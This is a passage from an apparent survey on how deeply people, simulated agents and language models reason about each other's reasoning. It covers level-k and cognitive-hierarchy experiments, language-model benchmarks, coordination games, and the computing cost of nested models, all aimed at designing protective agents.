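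The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell quickly, and in one group the median went from 33 to 10. Players reasoned about as far as before, but from a new starting point. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, level 2 remained the most common level in every later round. Nagel thinks a simple learning rule explains the changes better than growing depth does. Under this rule, players who aimed too high relative to the previous average aim lower next time, and those who aimed too low aim higher. About 73% of the adjustments by players who had not won fitted this rule.

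### How common is each depth?

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed the cognitive-hierarchy model, whose players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The model needs a figure for how common each level is. Because each further step takes more working memory, they assume that the number of players at level *k*, divided by the number at level *k* − 1, is τ/*k*, which shrinks as *k* grows. This gives a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level *k* is

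f(*k*) = e^(−τ) · τ^*k* / *k*!

Here τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues suggest a τ of 1.5 for predicting behaviour in new games, which gives the following shares and guesses.

| Level | Depth | Share of players | Guess if others are all one level lower | Guess if others are a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
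| 3 | 2 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 or more | 3 or more | 7% | 10 or less | About 23 |

A level-2 player in this model thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, because those levels occur in the ratio 22 to 33. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, which is 27. Guesses barely change above level 2, because the few deeper reasoners hardly affect the average.

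About 56% of players are at level 0 or 1 and do not represent anyone else as reasoning. Another 25% are at depth 1, and 19% are deeper. A protective agent that assumed everyone was at depth 1 would be wrong about three people in four.

The average varies a lot between groups. Camerer and colleagues chose τ for each group to match its average guess. The values in the last column come from applying the Poisson formula to their estimates.

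| Group | Average guess | Estimated τ | Implied share at depth 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Eighty-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 | 30% |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 | 67% |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 | 77% |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 23.0 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 | 88% |

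Some of these groups were small (20 chief executives and 16 economists), and the newspaper readers chose to take part. Still, an agent designed around the typical figure of 1.5 would badly misjudge a group of game theorists.

In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested whether people expect others to reason at a mixture of levels. They had some participants play games and others predict what those players had done. The predictors often expected a few naive players as well as players who would best-respond to the naive ones, much as the cognitive hierarchy model assumes.

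A mixture of levels can also produce surprisingly good coordination. In one experiment, players decide at the same time, without communicating, whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. About the right number usually enter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the cognitive-hierarchy model, deeper players enter when they expect too few shallower players to enter and stay out when they expect too many, as if they were choosing last. People deciding whether to respond to an emergency face a similar problem.

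### Predicting behaviour in a new game

A protective agent will often have to predict people in situations that nobody has studied. Camerer and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by estimating τ from four sets of games and using it to predict play in a fifth. They measured the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of players who chose each action. In one set of simple two-player games, the model's error was 0.034, compared with 0.204 for equilibrium. Its error was also lower than equilibrium's in the other four sets, though only barely in the market-entry games.

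A weakness of the plain Poisson model is that everyone above level 0 always chooses the best response to what they expect others to do. Real people make mistakes, and they make mistakes that lose them little more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. Economists call models with this property *quantal response* models. Camerer and colleagues found that adding quantal response improved the fit only a little in most of the games they studied. The plain model did less well in later comparisons on larger collections of games, and models that combined a few levels of reasoning with noisy choices predicted unseen play better.

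### Deeper reasoning in competitive games

People seem to reason more deeply in some competitive games. In 2012 the psychologist Adam Goodie, with Prashant Doshi and Diana Young, published experiments with games in which two players take turns choosing whether to stay or move on, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

An invented example shows how such a game can require players to reason deeply about each other. Ann and Ben move a token along five squares labeled A to E, and the game ends when either player leaves the token where it is or when it reaches E. The token's final square sets Ann's chance of winning a prize, and Ben wins it if she doesn't.

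| Square | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben | Nobody |
| Ann's chance of winning | 40% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 20% |

When the token is on B, Ben at depth 0 sees only that C is worse for Ann, so he moves on. At depth 1 he expects Ann to continue from C to D, where she has a 70% chance, so he stays. At depth 2 he realises that Ann will stop at C because she will expect him to move from D to E, so he moves on. Ann needs depth 3 to predict what Ben will do at depth 2, and if she predicts it, she stays on A.

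Ben makes the same move at depths 0 and 2, like the driver on the narrow road. A second game could show which depth he is using. If E gave Ann a 60% chance, he would stay on B at depth 2 but still move on at depth 0.

Goodie and colleagues had people play against programs that reasoned at depth 0, 1 or 2. The participants believed their opponents were human, and their choices were consistent with reasoning up to depth 3. In a University of Georgia statement, Goodie said people do this "fairly easily and automatically" if the game is simple and competitive.

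Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, then fitted interactive POMDPs to these choices. The simulated player reasoned at depth 3 and learned which type of opponent it faced. To match the real participants, it had to choose noisily and learn slowly. The parameter γ sets the learning speed. It is 1 for an ideal learner, and lower values weaken the effect of each observation. In the version that also allowed for mistakes by the opponent, γ was 0.16 for people facing depth-0 opponents, 0.05 for depth 1 and 0.22 for depth 2. If a move is ten times as likely from one type of opponent as from another, an ideal learner multiplies the odds by 10, while a learner with a γ of 0.16 multiplies them by about 1.5.

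Qu and colleagues compared these models with a simpler one that counts the opponent's past moves and gives less weight to older ones. The table shows each model's mean squared error in predicting how often participants made the right choice.

| Model of the participant | Error with depth-0 opponents | Error with depth-2 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, allowing for opponent's mistakes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
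| I-POMDP, not allowing for them | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Counting past moves | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |

This is good evidence against simple counting, but people could have used another shortcut that Qu and colleagues did not test. The participants also played the same type of opponent repeatedly, which gave them time to learn.

Competition alone does not seem to be enough to make people reason deeply about one another. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examined matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. It reports that many children and adults appeared to reason about their opponent, but that a simpler strategy of reacting to the previous round often fitted their play better. The difference may arise because Ann can work backwards from the last square, while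 matching pennies has no last move to start from.

### Is depth a stable trait?

A person's depth of reasoning can change from game to game, so a protective agent cannot measure it once and use it everywhere. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) found that people's levels of reasoning were fairly consistent across one family of similar games but virtually uncorrelated across another. The ranking of players also changed, so someone who reasoned further than a colleague in one game might not do so in the next. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not predict people's levels either.

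Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta offered an explanation of how deeply people reason in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016). In their model, a person takes another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the effort. Higher stakes make another step more worthwhile, and skill makes it easier. People can notice the effort. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) quote a participant whose head was "hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

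Alaoui and Penta also separate how far people can reason from how far they think their opponent will. Someone who can reason to depth 3 but expects an opponent at depth 0 should act at depth 1. In the guessing game, a game theorist who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, the same as a person who cannot reason past that step. In their experiments, people generally acted at a greater depth when the rewards were higher or when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated.

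Camerer and colleagues also found signs that people reason more deeply when more money is at stake. In one guessing game, the estimated average level roughly doubled when they raised the payment from $1 to $4 per round. But only 14 people played for the higher amount, and the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlapped.

The second part of Alaoui and Penta's account may matter more for a protective agent. A driver who expects automated cars to follow simple rules may reason about them at depth 1, even if capable of more. If the driver starts to believe the cars predict human reactions, the driver could reason more deeply, and the cars' forecasts would then be out of date.

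### How far can language models follow the chain?

Language models can follow much longer chains of reasoning about one another than people usually do, at least when someone tells them how far to go. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* tested four models on four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The right reply is always one level above the opponent, so the models had to play at levels 1 to 10, or depths 0 to 9.

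In one game, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and score that many points. A player gets a bonus of 24 points for choosing exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 points for choosing exactly 1 less. A naive player chooses 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at the tenth level of reasoning.

The researchers measured each model's depth of reasoning in two ways. *Behavioural depth* comes from the number the model submits, so in this game a choice of 58 counts as level 6, or depth 5. *Stated depth* comes from its written reasoning. Another language model, which could not see the submitted number, identified the choice the first model expected its opponent to make. An expected choice of 60 belongs to level 5, so the stated level is 6. Stated depth would be greater than behavioural depth if a model wrote out a long chain of reasoning and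 then ignored it, and smaller if a model reached a good answer without explaining it.

The two measures agreed closely when the prompt gave the opponent's level. The agreement may be somewhat overstated because the comparison leaves out trials in which either measure was unclear, and confused reasoning is more likely to make a measure unclear.

The ring game guards against a shortcut that works in the number game, where a model could find the level-10 answer by subtracting 2 ten times without thinking about any opponent. In the ring game, five players sit in a circle and the correct answers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that kept subtracting 3 would get the fifth answer wrong.

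| Model | Exact level, number game | Exact level, ring game | Within one level, ring game | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 41% | 98% | One level too low above level 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% | 86% | 98% | No consistent one |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 71% | 81% | Loses accuracy at levels 9 and 10 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% | 87% | 89% | No consistent one |

Sonnet's individual steps were usually correct, but its chain of reasoning was one step too short. The prompt's wording, rather than a limit on Sonnet's reasoning, may have caused this. The prompt described opponents up to level 4 in words, such as "basic strategic thinker", but gave only a number for higher levels, and Sonnet's errors began where the wording changed. Sonnet may have played at the opponent's level instead of one above it.

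### Inferring depth from past choices

A protective agent will rarely be told how deeply a stranger reasons. In a second test, the models saw 30 of the opponent's earlier choices but no description of the opponent. Even with the least noisy histories, exact accuracy fell to 55–66% in the ring game. It was 10–18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game, but stayed above 80% in the number game.

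The two lowest results are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they appear. In the bargaining game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent should demand 19, so the scoring accepts only 18 as a reply. But the study deliberately added noise to the opponent's choices. With its settings, a level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Against that opponent, demanding 18 would earn 5.9 on average and demanding 15 would earn 10.5, so a model that replied sensibly to the choices it saw would be marked wrong.

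The auction has the same problem. Both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. The best bid against a noisy level-1 opponent is 3, but the scoring treats 2 as correct. Between 78% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the answer scored as correct. The low scores may therefore partly reflect good replies to noisy opponents. Knowing an opponent's level is also not always enough to choose the best action, because the size and direction of the opponent's mistakes matter.

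Models were more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. DeepSeek's accuracy, for example, was 21% in those trials and 10% in the rest. But these statements may not have caused the higher accuracy. Sonnet made them in only 6% of trials, yet its overall accuracy was about 21%, slightly higher than the other models' 17% to 18%.

None of these tests shows how deeply a model reasons by default. The closest evidence in the study's review of earlier work is from Kader and Lee, who in 2024 repeated a set of guessing games, designed for people, with language models. Models trained for reasoning played at about level 3 (depth 2), while people averaged below level 2 (depth 1). Those models are old, and the four in the newer study are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so neither result is an upper limit on how deeply models can reason.

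### Reasoning stored in habits

Someone can act like a deep reasoner by following a rule they learned earlier, and language models may do this with famous games. The same review describes experiments in which models did much worse on games with unfamiliar payoffs than on well-known ones. In other experiments, models kept playing the textbook strategy after the payoffs had changed and made it wrong.

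In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied learned rules in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and use each other's hints about colour or rank to decide when a card is safe to play. Fukushima and Puphal calculated the exact chance that each play would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They then subtracted the actual failure rate and called the difference the *convention gap*. If plays with a calculated 40% chance of failing fail only 1% of the time, the gap is 39 percentage points, and the players have probably found extra meaning in the hints.

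Fukushima and Puphal compared people with trained game-playing agents at five levels. The level-1 agent learned to treat its partner's past actions as random, so it took hints literally. Each later level learned to interpret those actions as if the partner played like the level before. The five levels correspond roughly to depths 0 to 4, though Fukushima and Puphal warn that they are not true cognitive-hierarchy levels. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. For people, it was 26.2 points across 425 online games.

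As a measure of depth, this would put people above depth 4, far beyond most of Nagel's players. But the people in these games belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. In one convention, the *finesse*, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card that nobody has hinted at. Plays that fit this pattern should have failed 70% of the time but failed only 6% of the time. A player who knows the finesse only has to remember which card to play, instead of working out why the partner gave such an odd hint. Pairs who had played just one recorded game together still had a gap of 22 points.

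The agents also did their recursive reasoning during training, which built it into their habits, and did not simulate their partners during play. Fukushima and Puphal tried to describe the human results as a Poisson mixture of the five agent levels, but could not get a usable estimate of people's depth of reasoning. In 16 of the 20 situations they examined, people's gaps were larger than those of every agent level. Where people and agents shared a convention, such as playing the newest card straight after a colour hint, people resembled agents at level 2 or 3.

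Nagel's first round is therefore a better guide to how people reason about something unfamiliar, while the Hanabi results better reflect how trained people act in situations they have practised. A protective agent can predict a practised response at depth 0 by learning the pattern. For example, a pilot who has been drilled to respond to "climb" automatically is easier to predict than one who stops to consider what the other crew will do.

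Learning people's habits from examples works less well for rare situations. Fukushima and Puphal trained a program to imitate human players from 1,700 games. It picked up the common colour-hint convention, but when it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time. People who did this failed much less often than the literal odds predicted. Such plays made up only about 1% of the training data, and the program had learned that people sometimes make them without learning when they are safe.

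## When does an extra level of modeling help, and when does it hurt?

An agent that can reason to depth 3 or 4 won't necessarily outdo human players, even though few people in Nagel's guessing game reasoned beyond depth 1. In simulations, where a programmer can set each agent's depth exactly, the gains from extra depth shrink quickly, and sometimes an extra level makes an agent do worse. This is hard to check with human players because nobody can set their depth.

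### Four competitive games

De Weerd and colleagues set simulated agents against each other in four games. One was rock–paper–scissors, and another had five moves, each losing to exactly one other. In rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, each of the five moves loses to two others. In Limited Bidding, each player holds tokens worth 1 to 5 and plays one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round. Anyone who plays at random breaks even on average in all four games, so modeling helps only if the opponent's play has a pattern.

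Every agent starts at depth 0 and relies on deeper predictions only as they prove right. For each depth above 0, it keeps a confidence c between 0 and 1. A correct prediction changes c to λ + (1 − λ)c and a wrong one changes it to (1 − λ)c, where λ is the agent's learning speed. With λ = 0.5, three correct predictions raise the confidence from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, and one mistake then cuts it to 0.44. Confidence in a greater depth grows only when the lower depths got the move wrong, which keeps the agent from crediting its opponent with more depth than the evidence requires.

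The table shows how agents did against opponents whose maximum order was one lower. Scores in Limited Bidding run from −1 to 1.

| Agent's maximum order | Rock–paper–scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wins on average if λ is above 0.1 | Wins on average if λ is above 0.08 |
| 2 | Wins by slightly less | Wins if λ is above 0.12, with a score 0.13 lower on average |
| 3 | Wins narrowly, and can lose to a slow learner | Barely wins, scoring above 0.1 only if the opponent learns nothing |
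| 4 | No gain; the faster learner wins | No gain |

The third order adds so little because the opponent keeps changing its strategy, which makes it hard to exploit. Suppose an agent that can reach depth 3 meets one that can reach depth 2. Both begin at depth 0. Each moves up to depth 1 when its first-order predictions work, then to depth 2 when its second-order predictions work. The shallower agent's predictions now all fail, because predicting a depth-2 opponent takes depth 3, and it drifts back to depth 0. The deeper agent responds by playing at depth 1, which the shallower agent can recognise, so the shallower agent climbs again.

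De Weerd and colleagues considered whether third-order modeling gained little in rock–paper–scissors because three moves allow only three different predictions. They ruled this out because it also gained little in the five-move version. Lizard–Spock generally reduced the gains from modeling, because an opponent there often has two equally good replies. If the opponent picks between them at random, even a correct model of its reasoning predicts the wrong move half the time.

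Modeling was not always the best use of an agent's memory. In rock–paper–scissors, an agent seemed to benefit more from remembering additional past moves than from modeling its opponent's beliefs. In Limited Bidding, however, modeling had benefits that a longer memory did not.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

The same researchers studied negotiation in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022). Two rival bidders want coloured chips that a third player holds. Players use the chips to move across a board of coloured tiles toward their goals. Both bidders offer a swap simultaneously, and the third player accepts whichever offer benefits it more, or neither. A bidder at depth 0 learns from experience how often the third player accepts each offer. At depth 1, it also predicts the rival's offer.

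Suppose a bidder can get 75 points by offering the third player 55, or 70 points by offering 60. It predicts that its rival is equally likely to offer the third player 55 points or something unacceptable. The bidder's first offer would then tie half the time and lose half of those ties, so it would succeed 75% of the time and be worth about 56 points on average. The second offer would always succeed and be worth 70, so predicting the rival leads the bidder to be more generous to the third player.

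When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for 1,000 practice games, a depth-0 bidder gained about 15 points from negotiating with a depth-0 rival. A depth-1 bidder gained 16.8 points against the same rival, and further depth added nothing. Against rivals that modeled others, depth 2 and depth 3 each brought a further gain, but depth 4 did not.

These gains depended on the rival not changing its modeling depth. Each bidder had a reason to go deeper, but when both moved from depth 0 to depth 2, each ended up with slightly less, 14.4 points, while the third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1. That outcome is good if the bidders are there to serve the third player, but poor if the aim is to protect a bidder.

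Modeling helped more when every game had a new board, chips and goals. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible boards, so a depth-0 bidder almost never saw the same one twice, and it gained nothing on average. Bidders that modeled others did better because they could use the new goals to work out what the other players would want.

This comparison probably exaggerates the value of depth, because the depth-0 bidder was unusually weak. It initially assumed that the third player would accept anything, even a demand for all its chips, and it could not apply what it learned on one board to similar boards. A depth-0 agent that could generalise would presumably have gained something.

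Vidal and Durfee's *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* found a similar result in a simulated market, which was a better test of when modeling helps. Eight sellers competed for five buyers over 10,000 auctions. Sellers named a price, and the buyer discovered the quality only after paying. A "0-level" seller learned by trial and error which price earned the most. A "1-level" seller recorded what each rival had bid and what each buyer had accepted, and calculated its best price from that. This seller's modeling falls between depths 0 and 1, because it predicts particular agents but only from their past behaviour.

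A single 1-level seller had no advantage over 0-level rivals when all the goods were of equal quality, because prices settled and sellers could eventually find the right one by trial and error. When quality differed, prices kept changing, and the number of auctions the 1-level seller won rose roughly linearly with how often the price changed between auctions. The 1-level seller could learn directly from its rivals' bids, which took fewer auctions than learning from its own profits. Vidal and Durfee suggest that a seller could measure price changes to estimate how much it would gain from modeling, although the exact relationship depended on who else was in the market.

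A protective agent could use the same test to tell whether it can rely on its co-actors' habits or must work out what they want and know.

### When the other agent is not one level below

Vidal and Durfee also varied the buyers' level of modeling. A 0-level buyer knows only how satisfying its purchases at each price have been, so a seller of cheap, poor goods can charge a high price and pass for a better seller. A 1-level buyer remembers what quality each seller delivered. Against such buyers, the 1-level seller earned less than a 0-level seller with identical goods. It wrongly treated the buyers as 0-level and charged too much, so they bought from its cheaper rival.

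The 1-level seller's advantage over 0-level rivals also shrank as more sellers adopted its method. Once more than four used it, a remaining 0-level seller earned more than a similar 1-level one. A 2-level seller, which modelled the others as 1-level, won an overwhelming share of auctions against 1-level sellers. But Vidal and Durfee gave it perfect models of everyone else, so this result is closer to an upper bound on the benefit of an extra level than to what a real seller should expect.

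An early experiment with language models also found that the value of an extra level depends on the opponent. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to simulate its opponents, and their simulations of others, in separate sessions before choosing its own move. They tested this on a five-player version of Nagel's guessing game, with a target of 80% of the average, and on a game in which players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought.

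| Game and opponents | Player at depth 1 | Player at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, naive opponents | 82% of rounds won | 77% |
| Guessing, depth-1 opponents | 52% | 60% |
| Drought, naive opponents | 9.4 days survived | 9.4 |
| Drought, depth-1 opponents | 6.8 days | 8.3 |

Going one level above the opponents helped in both games, and going two levels above did not. The guessing results are weak evidence, since each pairing played only ten games of ten rounds. A drop from 82% to 77% amounts to about five rounds and could easily be chance.

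The arithmetic of the guessing game also suggests that overthinking should do little harm there. According to the depth scores Zhang and colleagues report, naive GPT-4 opened with a guess of about 47, while the player opened with about 38 at depth 1 and 33 at depth 2. Against four naive opponents, the target would be about 36 in either case. Both guesses are much closer to that than 47 is, so either would win. The extra level lowers the guess a little further, whereas on the narrow road it reverses the driver's decision.

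### Cooperating at the wrong depth

An extra level of modeling can do much more harm when two partners have to coordinate their actions. Mu and colleagues tested this with language-model agents in a 15-round game. In each round, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each scores 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The agents began each game having just made the same choice. In one version, they could see only their partner's previous choice.

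Pairs one order apart scored the maximum of 75, while pairs at equal orders or two orders apart scored 0. If the pairs that scored 0 had flipped coins instead of reasoning, they would have averaged 37.5.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. The table shows how each order reasons about the next round.

| Agent's order | Prediction for the partner | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Will repeat A | Switches to B |
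| 1 | Will switch to B | Keeps A |
| 2 | Will keep A | Switches to B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and repeat this for the whole game. Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch, and neither does. An order-2 agent makes the same choice as an order-0 agent, so that pair also fails. An order-1 agent succeeds with an order-0 or order-2 agent, because one agent switches and the other stays.

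The table also shows a limit of this experiment. With only two choices, coordination depends on whether one agent's order is odd and the other's is even. An order-3 agent would keep A, so it would coordinate perfectly with an order-0 partner three orders below it. Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2, where the pairs that are one order apart are the same pairs that have one odd and one even order.

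They found similar gaps in more complicated tasks. In two navigation games, the agents had to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. In a cooking game, the agents had to make and deliver a soup in a cramped kitchen.

| Task | One order apart | Equal or two orders apart |
|---|---|---|
| A-or-B game, seeing the partner's last choice | 75 points | 0 points |
| A-or-B game, seeing running totals | 75 points | 0–22 points |
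| Navigation, wider grid (limit 30 steps) | About 6 steps | 23–30 steps |
| Navigation, narrower grid (limit 30 steps) | 7–8 steps | About 30 steps |
| Cooking (limit 100 steps) | 44–51 steps | 84–100 steps |

Some mismatched pairs scored a few points when each agent could see running totals of its partner's choices. An agent that alternates between A and B soon has nearly equal totals, so its partner can't clearly predict its next choice. A small random variation in one agent's choice could then break the deadlock.

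### Estimating a partner's depth

Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that does not assume a fixed order for its partner. It simulates the partner at orders 0, 1 and 2 and predicts the partner's next action from each simulation. It then picks one prediction, chooses the action that fits it, and checks which predictions were right.

They tried two standard methods for picking the prediction. *Follow-the-leader* uses the prediction of the simulated partner with the fewest errors so far. *Hedge* gives each simulated partner a weight, starting at 1, and multiplies it by about 0.37 after every error. It then picks a partner at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the order-1 prediction has been wrong once and the others never, Hedge picks it 16% of the time and each of the other two 42% of the time.

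Both methods worked well with partners of fixed order. When agents could see only the last choice, follow-the-leader scored 75 with partners at orders 0 and 2. It scored 70 with a partner at order 1, because its initial estimate was order 0 and it lost one round before correcting that estimate. Hedge scored between 70 and 73, slightly lower overall, because it sometimes acted on a doubtful prediction.

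Two follow-the-leader agents scored 0 when paired. Suppose again that both have just chosen A. Each assumes that the other is at order 0 and will switch, so both keep A. The order-1 prediction, that the partner would keep A, now has the best record, so both agents adopt it and switch to B. They clash again, and their error counts stay identical because each keeps adapting to the other's last move at the same time and in the same way.

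Two Hedge agents averaged 68. In the first round, each has a two-thirds chance of predicting that the other will switch, because two of its three simulated partners do, and otherwise predicts that it will stay. The two agents therefore have a 44% chance of making different predictions and so different choices. After that, all three simulated partners predict that the other agent will repeat its choice, and the pair can stay coordinated. The same random picks that lose Hedge a few points with fixed partners allow it to coordinate with a copy of itself.

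This result fits the theory behind the two methods. Hedge's extra errors compared with the best single prediction rule grow no faster than √(T log N), where T is the number of rounds and N the number of rules, even if the partner keeps changing. Follow-the-leader has a tighter limit, proportional to log T, but only in stable conditions, which don't hold when the partner is adapting at the same time.

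In the cooking game, pairs of follow-the-leader agents did about as well as pairs of Hedge agents, finishing in 51 steps on average. The game has more possible actions and is harder to play well, so the two agents were probably less likely to copy each other's every move.

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agents with two programs that did not use language models, a simple planner and a trained game-playing agent. The adaptive agents usually classified both as order 0. Across a mixed set of partners, the adaptive agents finished in 48 to 49 steps on average, compared with 56 for the best fixed order. But the trained game-playing agent averaged 49 steps with no explicit model of its partners, so an agent can coordinate with strangers without explicitly estimating their order.

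### When a mismatch matters less

Adding a third choice, C, to the A-or-B game made mismatches much less harmful. The agents still scored only when they chose differently, but whatever the partner chose, two of the three choices would now score. Mismatched pairs averaged 40.5 to 66 points when they could see the partner's last choice. Pairs one order apart did worse than before, averaging 46.5 to 74.

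Random choices would average 50 points in this version, so part of the improvement comes from the easier game. Mu and colleagues also raised the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their output is, from 0.1 to 0.9. Randomness helps mismatched pairs escape deadlock and makes any partner harder to predict. Since the game and the temperature changed at the same time, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

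Among pairs one order apart, an order-1 agent with an order-2 partner scored lowest. In this game, the partner must guess which of two equally good choices the order-1 agent will make. The same problem reduced the value of modeling in lizard–Spock. When a co-actor has several good options, a precise forecast of its choice is less useful to a protective agent, but the agent is also less likely to need one.

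### Is two levels a general limit?

In *Agents That Model Agents*, Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should model one another to exactly two levels. Their setting is future 6G mobile networks, where language-model agents would manage radio equipment and send each other reports. An agent that receives a report must decide how much to trust it.

With one level of modeling, they argue, the agent can read the sender's claim but does not know what a competent sender with the same data should have claimed. A second level supplies that expectation, which the agent can check against the network's measurements. A third level would model what the sender believes about the receiver's beliefs, which no instrument in the network measures. They also cite the *data-processing inequality*, by which later steps in a chain cannot carry more information about the starting point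 than earlier steps if each step depends only on the one before.

One study simulated a "signalling storm", in which so many devices try to reconnect at once that a cell's data channels look empty. Four of the five agents wrongly concluded that the cell was idle, including the one that had to decide what to do. That agent chose correctly in 0% of trials at the study's depth 0, 5% at depth 1, 100% at depth 2 and 8% at depth 3.

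The trust scores point to another explanation for the success at depth 2. Each score is a sender's stated confidence divided by the gap between its report and the expected one. The only correct sender had a confidence of 40, while the three mistaken senders had about 3 each. Its report was further from the expected one than two of the mistaken reports were (a gap of 6.7, compared with 2.6 and 2.7), so it scored highest because it was far more confident. A rule of trusting the most confident sender would have picked it without modeling anyone. That rule would fail against a confidently wrong sender, which the second level is meant to catch, but this test didn't include one.

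The data-processing inequality does not establish two levels as a limit either. It establishes that information cannot increase along the chain, but not that it runs out at the third step. Suppose each step passes on a yes-or-no fact correctly 90% of the time. The answer is right 90% of the time after one step, 82% after two and 76% after three. Accuracy falls gradually, and the answer after three steps is still better than a guess.

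The inequality also assumes that no new evidence arrives, but agents who keep interacting get new evidence from each other's actions. Players in the A-or-B game can't observe what a partner believes about them, but each of the partner's choices supports or contradicts a prediction based on that belief. The negotiating bidders gained from a third order in the same indirect way.

Chergui and colleagues also count levels inconsistently. They first define level 2 as an agent's belief about what a peer believes about the agent's own state. They later reject level 3 because it concerns what the peer believes about the receiver's beliefs, which is nearly the same thing. The expectation in their trust score is only depth 1, because it requires the receiver to work out what a sender would conclude from its own data.

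The argument supports a narrower rule. In the simulated storm, no sender chose its report by predicting how the receiver would react, so there was no deeper reasoning for a third level of modeling to capture. With co-actors like these, an agent should stop at a simple model of what they can see and how they interpret it. It should also give little weight to any model whose predictions it cannot test. Neither point justifies stopping at that depth with a driver or an attacker who does predict the agent's reactions.

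### Relative and absolute depth

An agent's depth relative to the other agents explains these results better than its absolute depth. The agent gains by modeling one level above an opponent, but with a partner it can do equally well one level below or above. In the A-or-B game, an order-0 agent and an order-2 agent both scored 75 with an order-1 partner. A protective agent that joins colleagues who already predict it well may therefore do best to keep its own modeling simple and let them adjust.

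Absolute depth matters mainly because it limits what the agent can recognise. A high limit does little harm if the agent can also act below it, as with the level of an interactive POMDP. The agents in de Weerd and colleagues' competitive games could do this, and they did about as well against opponents several orders below them as against those one order below. Mu and colleagues' agents each used a fixed order and failed with partners two orders away.

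Identical agents are a harder case. Two copies of a fixed-depth agent are mismatched whatever depth the designer chooses, because their depths are equal. This could easily happen, since an operator may well run many copies of the same program. Making both copies deeper only changes which mistake they share, and making both adaptive helps only if something, such as Hedge's random picks, leads them to act differently.

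## What does each further level cost to compute?

In the two-guard example, each extra level of modeling takes one subtraction and one division. A guard could reason to depth 100 almost instantly, because it has only one colleague and considers only one way that the colleague might reason. Most protective agents have to predict more people and know less about them, so the work grows very quickly with depth.

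Suppose each of *n* agents considers *m* candidate models of every other agent. The candidates might differ in what the other agent has seen or what it wants. At depth 1, an agent must evaluate *m*(*n* − 1) models. At depth 2, each of those contains another *m*(*n* − 1), because the modeled agent also has *n* − 1 others to predict. The nested models form a tree with (*m*(*n* − 1))^*k* leaves at depth *k*.

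| Agents | Candidate models of each | Leaves at depth 1 | Leaves at depth 2 | Leaves at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 490 | 240,100 | About 118 million |

These figures are upper limits. If the same model appears in several places in the tree, a program can solve it once and reuse the answer.

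### Planning for every model

Solving an interactive POMDP requires solving a planning problem for every model considered. With at most M models at each level, solving a level-*l* problem amounts to solving O(M^*l*) ordinary POMDPs. With 100 models per level, there are about 100 planning problems at level 1 and a million at level 3.

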